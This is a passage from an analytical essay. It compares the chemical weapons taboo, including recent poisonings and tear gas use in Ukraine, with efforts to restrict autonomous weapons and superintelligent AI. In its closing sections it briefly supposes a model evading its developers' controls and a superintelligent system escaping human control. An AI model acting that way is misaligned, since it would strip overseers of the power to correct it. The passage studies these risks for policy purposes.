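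Russia rejected the finding. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, demanded the test results and chemical formulas, and its London embassy accused Western politicians of "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he had no reason to question the European conclusion. Navalny's supporters had smuggled the samples out of Russia, and unlike in 2020, the OPCW did not collect its own. The evidence is therefore harder for outsiders to check than in the earlier case, although agreement among five governments makes a laboratory error unlikely.

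In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then the director-general, said it was legally irrelevant whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory, because using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon. He said chemists have synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but abandoned it because it was too dangerous. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Arias did not rule on who killed Navalny.

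### Does assassination test the same norm?

An assassination with poison therefore breaks the same legal rule as a gas attack on a town. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also treats both as breaches of a single norm, and includes the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport.

The poisonings test the taboo differently because a poisoning also breaks the rules against murder and against sending killers into another country. A shooting in Salisbury would have caused some of the same outrage, and the responses to other Russian killings give a rough idea of how much. In 2019 a gunman shot Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a former Chechen commander, in a Berlin park, and a German court found that the Russian state had ordered it. Germany expelled four diplomats over the case. Britain also expelled four in 2007, after the killing of Alexander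 Litvinenko with radioactive polonium. The much larger number of expulsions in 2018 suggests that the nerve agent mattered. But relations with Russia had worsened since 2007, and the attack in Salisbury endangered more bystanders than the one in Berlin.

Assassination is also a useful test of the taboo because it needs so little material. Few states followed Assad partly because few had chemical arsenals left, but many more could make enough nerve agent to kill one person. Only Russia and North Korea have been publicly accused of using nerve agents for assassination in these years. This is modest evidence for a taboo, because a gun is usually simpler and most governments do not assassinate their opponents abroad at all.

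### Ukraine: what laboratories have confirmed

The allegations from Ukraine involve far more incidents than the poisonings, and mostly a much milder chemical, the tear gas CS. The CWC bans CS in warfare partly because soldiers under a gas attack cannot tell at once whether the gas is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. A Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use CS to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open.

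The best-documented incident was on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukrainian border guards told the OPCW that they heard a drone and then something hitting the floor of their trench. The soldier who went to look smelled something pungent, salivated heavily and left with streaming eyes. The object was a metal canister about ten centimetres long, marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic. According to OPCW (2024), two laboratories separately found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

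OPCW (2025) covers three further incidents in October 2024, and a later report, OPCW (2025), covers one in February 2025. Laboratories found CS in all four. The OPCW has now confirmed a banned riot control agent in five incidents, all in one district, but has not said who used it. Arias explained in March 2026 that the 2018 decision letting the OPCW identify perpetrators applied only to Syria, and that OPCW members would have to vote to extend that power to another country.

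Ukraine therefore conducted its own investigation with technical help from the OPCW, which circulated the 79-page report in November 2026. Ukraine concluded that a Russian Mavic 3 drone had dropped the grenade at Illinka. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) notes that investigators found a video of the drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of samples and digital evidence met its standards, but did not make the attribution itself. On 19 November, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that they accuse him of ordering attacks in which Russian troops dropped at least seven chemical grenades.

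Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy to the OPCW called the Telegram post a fabrication. But Meduza had reported in May 2023 that a Kremlin-backed news channel was describing the use of tear gas grenades against Ukrainian troops. If the Illinka video is also genuine, people on the Russian side have publicised what their government denies. Assad's government was more careful to keep its chlorine attacks out of its own media.

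### Ukraine: what governments allege

Ukraine's count of chemical incidents rose from about 1,400 in May 2024, according to the Atlantic Council, to more than 12,500 in March 2026, when Ukraine (2026) reported it to the OPCW. By November it exceeded 14,000. Ukraine says that troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of these cases. The figures come from a party to the war, and better recording may explain part of the rise. Nobody outside Ukraine has checked more than a tiny fraction of the incidents. Even if most of the reports were wrong, the rest would still far outnumber the chemical attacks that investigators documented in Syria, though the agent reported in Ukraine is far less deadly.

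A more serious charge is that Russia has used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent now used as a pesticide, against Ukrainian troops. The US State Department made this accusation in May 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence services did the same in July 2025. The Kremlin called the American accusation baseless. The three OPCW reports on Ukraine confirm CS but mention no finding of chloropicrin.

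The Atlantic Council describes chloropicrin as a riot control agent, but the CWC's definition of riot control agents excludes any chemical on its schedules, and chloropicrin is on Schedule 3. Comparing it to police tear gas therefore could not justify its use on the battlefield.

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces fired chloropicrin munitions in January and April 2026. Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own in July 2025, but in March 2026 Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the legal and technical terms. Without published laboratory results, Russia's charge has much less support than Ukraine's findings on CS.

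### Sudan

In May 2025 the United States said that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and imposed sanctions. It did not publish its evidence. News reports, citing American officials, identified the chemical as chlorine. Sudan denied the charge. If the charge is true, Sudan's army is the closest to an imitator of Assad, because it would have used a common industrial chemical as a weapon against its enemies in a civil war.

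Arias called the allegations a serious concern in March 2026, but said that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on its own initiative. Sudan thus faced much less international scrutiny than Syria had, and further action depended on another government's willingness to pursue the case.

### The taboo in late 2026

Price predicted that Syria's use of chemical weapons would not lead to a rush of violations, and it has not. Still, there have been more violations than that prediction might suggest, and Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, is accused of most of them. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, so the poisonings also suggest that it kept or rebuilt some chemical weapons capability.

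No government has claimed a right to use chemical weapons. The CWC has 193 members, the same number as in 2018. States do leave weapons treaties when they stop believing in them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the convention against landmines because they feared a Russian invasion. None of them proposed to leave the CWC, although Russian troops were by then widely accused of using gas.

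Private opposition to chemical weapons may be weaker than public statements suggest. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) reports three list experiments with Americans. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless items and another sees the same items plus a sensitive one, here support for using chemical weapons. People report only how many items they agree with, so they don't reveal their opinion on any single item. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who support the sensitive item. By comparing these results with answers to direct questions, the researchers estimated that 10% to 17% of Americans hid their true views on chemical weapons when asked openly. That people hide these views is a sign that the taboo exerts social pressure. But people who only pretend to oppose chemical weapons might openly support them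 if a popular leader defended their use.

Governments also apply the norm selectively. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using riot control agents in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand. A year earlier, Oman's Foreign Ministry announced that Oman had joined a group of 23 countries in condemning Israel's alleged use of chemical materials and riot control agents against Palestinian civilians (*Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons*, 2025). Both groups appealed to the same treaty, which suggests that the norm has support well beyond the West, but governments that condemn only their opponents give their allies little reason to stop.

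The institutions are under strain too. China Daily (2025) quotes a senior Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complaining that votes were replacing consensus at the OPCW. But requiring consensus would have let Russia and Syria block the attribution of attacks. Money is a more immediate problem. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The cut came while inspectors were still uncovering Assad's hidden programme, which Syria had told the OPCW it could not clear up alone. Such a cut can weaken a ban that depends on inspections, even if the American government still disapproves of chemical weapons and no one argues against the ban.

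In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned of normalisation. Her warning can be judged by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test for erosion, which is met when violations become common and other states stop calling them violations. Tear gas use in Ukraine is probably common, even allowing for heavy over-counting, but dozens of governments still call it a breach of the treaty. The known cases involving nerve agents and other lethal chemicals since 2018 are too few to call common. The danger is that tear gas becomes an ordinary part of trench warfare even as governments keep condemning it, and that armies then find it easier to move on to chloropicrin or something worse.

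## What the record suggests for prohibitions on dangerous uses of AI

In a Hoover Institution essay on how law might restrain AI in war, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco compares the ban on gas with the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which spread out on impact and cause severe wounds. Many colonial powers argued that the bullet ban covered only wars between European nations, and its enforcement was weak. The ban on gas began with similar gaps but later gained inspectors and near-universal support. Trabucco urges governments to adapt the law to military AI now rather than wait for a catastrophe to create the political will.

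The history of gas only partly supports her. The 1899 ban came before the weapon and gave later diplomats something to build on, but it did not stop gas warfare in 1915. The stronger rules of 1925 and 1993 both followed mass use.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states could limit particular uses. They give stigma less weight than Price does, arguing that fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war and international condemnation does not. Yet they point out that far more states would use gas if only military value counted, since forcing an enemy to fight in masks is an advantage. They attribute the restraint partly to the suffering gas causes, which leaves room for Price's argument.

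A stigma could also attach to AI development as a whole. Proponents of this idea argue that if the public came to see the work as evil, researchers would leave the field, investors would withdraw, and governments would agree on bans much more easily. A full ban on gas came only in 1993, nearly eighty years after Ypres, although proponents cite it as an example of how readily law follows outrage. Stopping AI development would also deprive many people of something they value, whereas few people outside the armies lost anything when states gave up gas.

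Price seems not to have applied his account to AI, so any use of it in this area is someone else's inference. He has written about landmines as well as gas, but none of the selected publications on his UBC page, *Richard Price*, mentions AI or autonomous weapons in its title.

### What helped the chemical taboo, and what AI has instead

"No gas" is an easy rule for soldiers to understand. Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" lacks this clarity, because people disagree about what counts as AI, and armies use it for maintenance schedules as well as for weapons. They compare it to pledging, in the late nineteenth century, to fight without industrial technology. A narrower rule might be clear enough. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions flatly prohibit the weapons and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions, and an AI treaty could do the same. But states have not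 yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

Gas also remained unfamiliar to most civilians. AI is already part of civilian life, so a stigma would probably have to attach to a particular act, such as letting a machine choose whom to kill. That stigma would also have less tradition behind it. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans tend to build on older bans, and the gas ban drew on ancient prohibitions of poison. The closest precedent for autonomous weapons may be the landmine, which also kills without anyone choosing the victim.

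Violators of the gas ban usually denied or excused what they had done. Price credits a 1986 article by Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie with the insight that such justifications, and other states' responses, can keep a broken norm valid. Without an agreed rule on AI, a government has no violation to deny or excuse. If states did agree on one, a government could easily deny breaking it by saying that a human had approved the strike.

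Outsiders would struggle to disprove a claim that a person chose an autonomous weapon's target. In Syria, inspectors could show that an attack had involved sarin even when they had no power to say who was responsible. With autonomous weapons, it is hard even to show that a banned weapon was used. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. Wreckage might therefore reveal who made a weapon but not whether a person chose its target. The best evidence would probably be the weapon's own records, which its user controls.

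The chemical ban also has the OPCW, which has its own inspectors and, despite Russia's opposition, gained the power to identify who used chemical weapons. No comparable body exists for AI.

Some third parties made real sacrifices to defend the chemical taboo, as when they expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury. Most of them had no chemical weapons to give up. But the states best able to punish a dangerous use of AI are often developing the same technology, so they would have to restrain themselves first. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join it.

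### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. One possible example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Bode and colleagues (2023) write that armed forces are reportedly using more and more systems that "could qualify" as autonomous weapons. This caution is justified, because an operator may still approve a strike by a weapon that can attack by itself. In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. At UN talks in November 2026, Brazil's delegate said the weapons were "already in use". These statements make some use likely, but they do not identify a strike that a machine carried out without a human decision.

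AI that helps people choose targets is easier to document. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's reporting, says Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The Guardian gave no source for that figure. It also cited investigative reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A system is not autonomous if a person approves each target, but ten people sharing 1,000 decisions an hour would have 36 seconds for each. Human approval could become a formality without any government announcing a policy change, much as tear gas could become an ordinary part of trench warfare.

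Governments that invest in autonomous weapons mostly defend them openly. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. A government ashamed of such weapons would be unlikely to choose that name, even if many of the command's systems still need human approval. Some military powers argue that international humanitarian law, which already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, is enough. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls under that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

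In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is closer to a dispute over validity than one over application, because these governments deny that a special rule is needed. So there is no taboo on autonomous weapons yet, though there may be the beginnings of a norm. By the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in the same week as the UN talks. That suggests even governments opposed to a treaty think they should be seen to support human control, though they have not settled what it requires.

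Most states want more than that. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and decides by consensus. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gave a similar count midway through the November conference.

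Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night. Supporters of a treaty had begun the week with majority backing for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on 21 November, they proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

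The CCW's members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report in 2028. The result could still be a binding treaty, but any member can prevent that. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that the Americans had at least looked for a compromise, while Russia had simply stalled.

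Support among other military powers was also weaker than it appeared from the headline numbers. In October, France and Germany had been among 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate. But in Geneva, Stanciuc reports, France proposed a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The American secretary of state pushed through a ban on gas in 1922 against the advice of experts, but no leading military power took on that role in 2026.

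Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. They did so with landmines in 1997, and the resulting treaty stigmatised the weapon even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But five European states have since renounced that treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, especially if its members believed they needed the weapons to defend themselves.

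### Limits on superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that leading AI companies would agree on the limits and prove their safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues the goals people intend, "may also be beyond our control".

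A refusal ever to build uncontrollable AI resembles a taboo. If a limit moves as safeguards improve, a company can legitimately pass it once it has met the requirements, so the limit resembles the Cold War treaties that capped missiles rather than a taboo. Scharre and Lamberth find that such complicated rules can work when few parties have to agree and the rules apply in peacetime. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so the first condition may hold for now. But a company that broke the agreement would gain an advantage over its competitors, and those competitors or governments would have to punish it.

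The Paris Call of 9 November is a broader pledge with less specific limits. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and the signatories commit to sharing information and developing early warning systems. The declaration sets no ceiling on capability and specifies no consequences for a signatory that breaks its promises. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

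Like the Paris Call, the Geneva Protocol had no penalties, but it still gave other states a standard by which to condemn violators. However, the Protocol banned a specific act. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had broken the Paris Call, for example by failing to install a working shutdown mechanism.

### Can states ban uses of a general-purpose technology?

The CWC bans chemicals by purpose, so it prohibits chlorine as a weapon but allows its use in water treatment. This approach helps answer the main objection to any prohibition on AI, which is that AI is already everywhere and has countless harmless uses. Scharre and Lamberth add that states managed to restrict some military products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, without limiting the civilian industry. They also find that early bans on new weapons are more likely to last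 when they focus on intent, as does the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Technical detail can leave loopholes. The 1899 declaration prohibited gas shells, and Germany got round it by releasing gas from cylinders.

This reply answers the claim that nobody could define a ban, but compliance would still be hard to check. OPCW inspectors can infer a chemical's purpose partly from quantities and equipment. Software provides fewer clues, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could install a forbidden update after the inspectors had left. They suggest regulating things that are easier to see. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their level of autonomy, but armies would then have to give up far more. In the Hoover Institution essay, Trabucco warns that attempts to ban a weapon usually collapse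 once it becomes central to military power, and small armed drones may already have reached that point.

Defining the ban by purpose helps even less with superintelligence. The CWC lets a factory hold dangerous chemicals for a peaceful purpose because the chemicals do not change that purpose. A superintelligent system built to cure diseases could still be dangerous if people could not control it. A limit on AI capability would be more like the treaty's one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals, which applies even to permitted purposes, but intelligence is far harder to measure than a quantity of nerve agent.

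### Where the comparison breaks down

Somebody has to decide to use gas, so a taboo can work by making leaders and officers unwilling to give the order. But an AI system may violate a prohibition without anyone choosing to. An autonomous weapon could mistake a school bus for a military vehicle, or a model could evade its developers' controls. Price's evidence consists largely of what violators say and how others respond. After an AI accident, a government could sincerely say that it had intended no violation, and other states might then excuse a string of accidents that they would have condemned as a policy.

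A norm could address part of this problem by holding governments and companies responsible for the decision to deploy a system, whatever it does afterwards. The Paris Call moves toward this by affirming that everyone involved with AI is responsible according to their role. But a stigma on reckless deployment would be harder to establish than one on gas, because people would have to agree on how much risk was reckless.

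Another limit is that a norm may not always get the chance to recover from a violation. Price asks whether norms recover, and the chemical record is somewhat encouraging, since the CWC followed Iraq's attacks and Syria's partial disarmament followed Ghouta. Other governments could respond because the attacks left them intact and able to act. The same would probably be true of most misuse of autonomous weapons. It might not be true if a superintelligent system escaped human control and the people who would have to respond had lost the power to do so. A prohibition would then have to be judged by how often it prevents the first violation, and by that measure the chemical taboo is a poor model because it did not stop Italy, Iraq or Syria.
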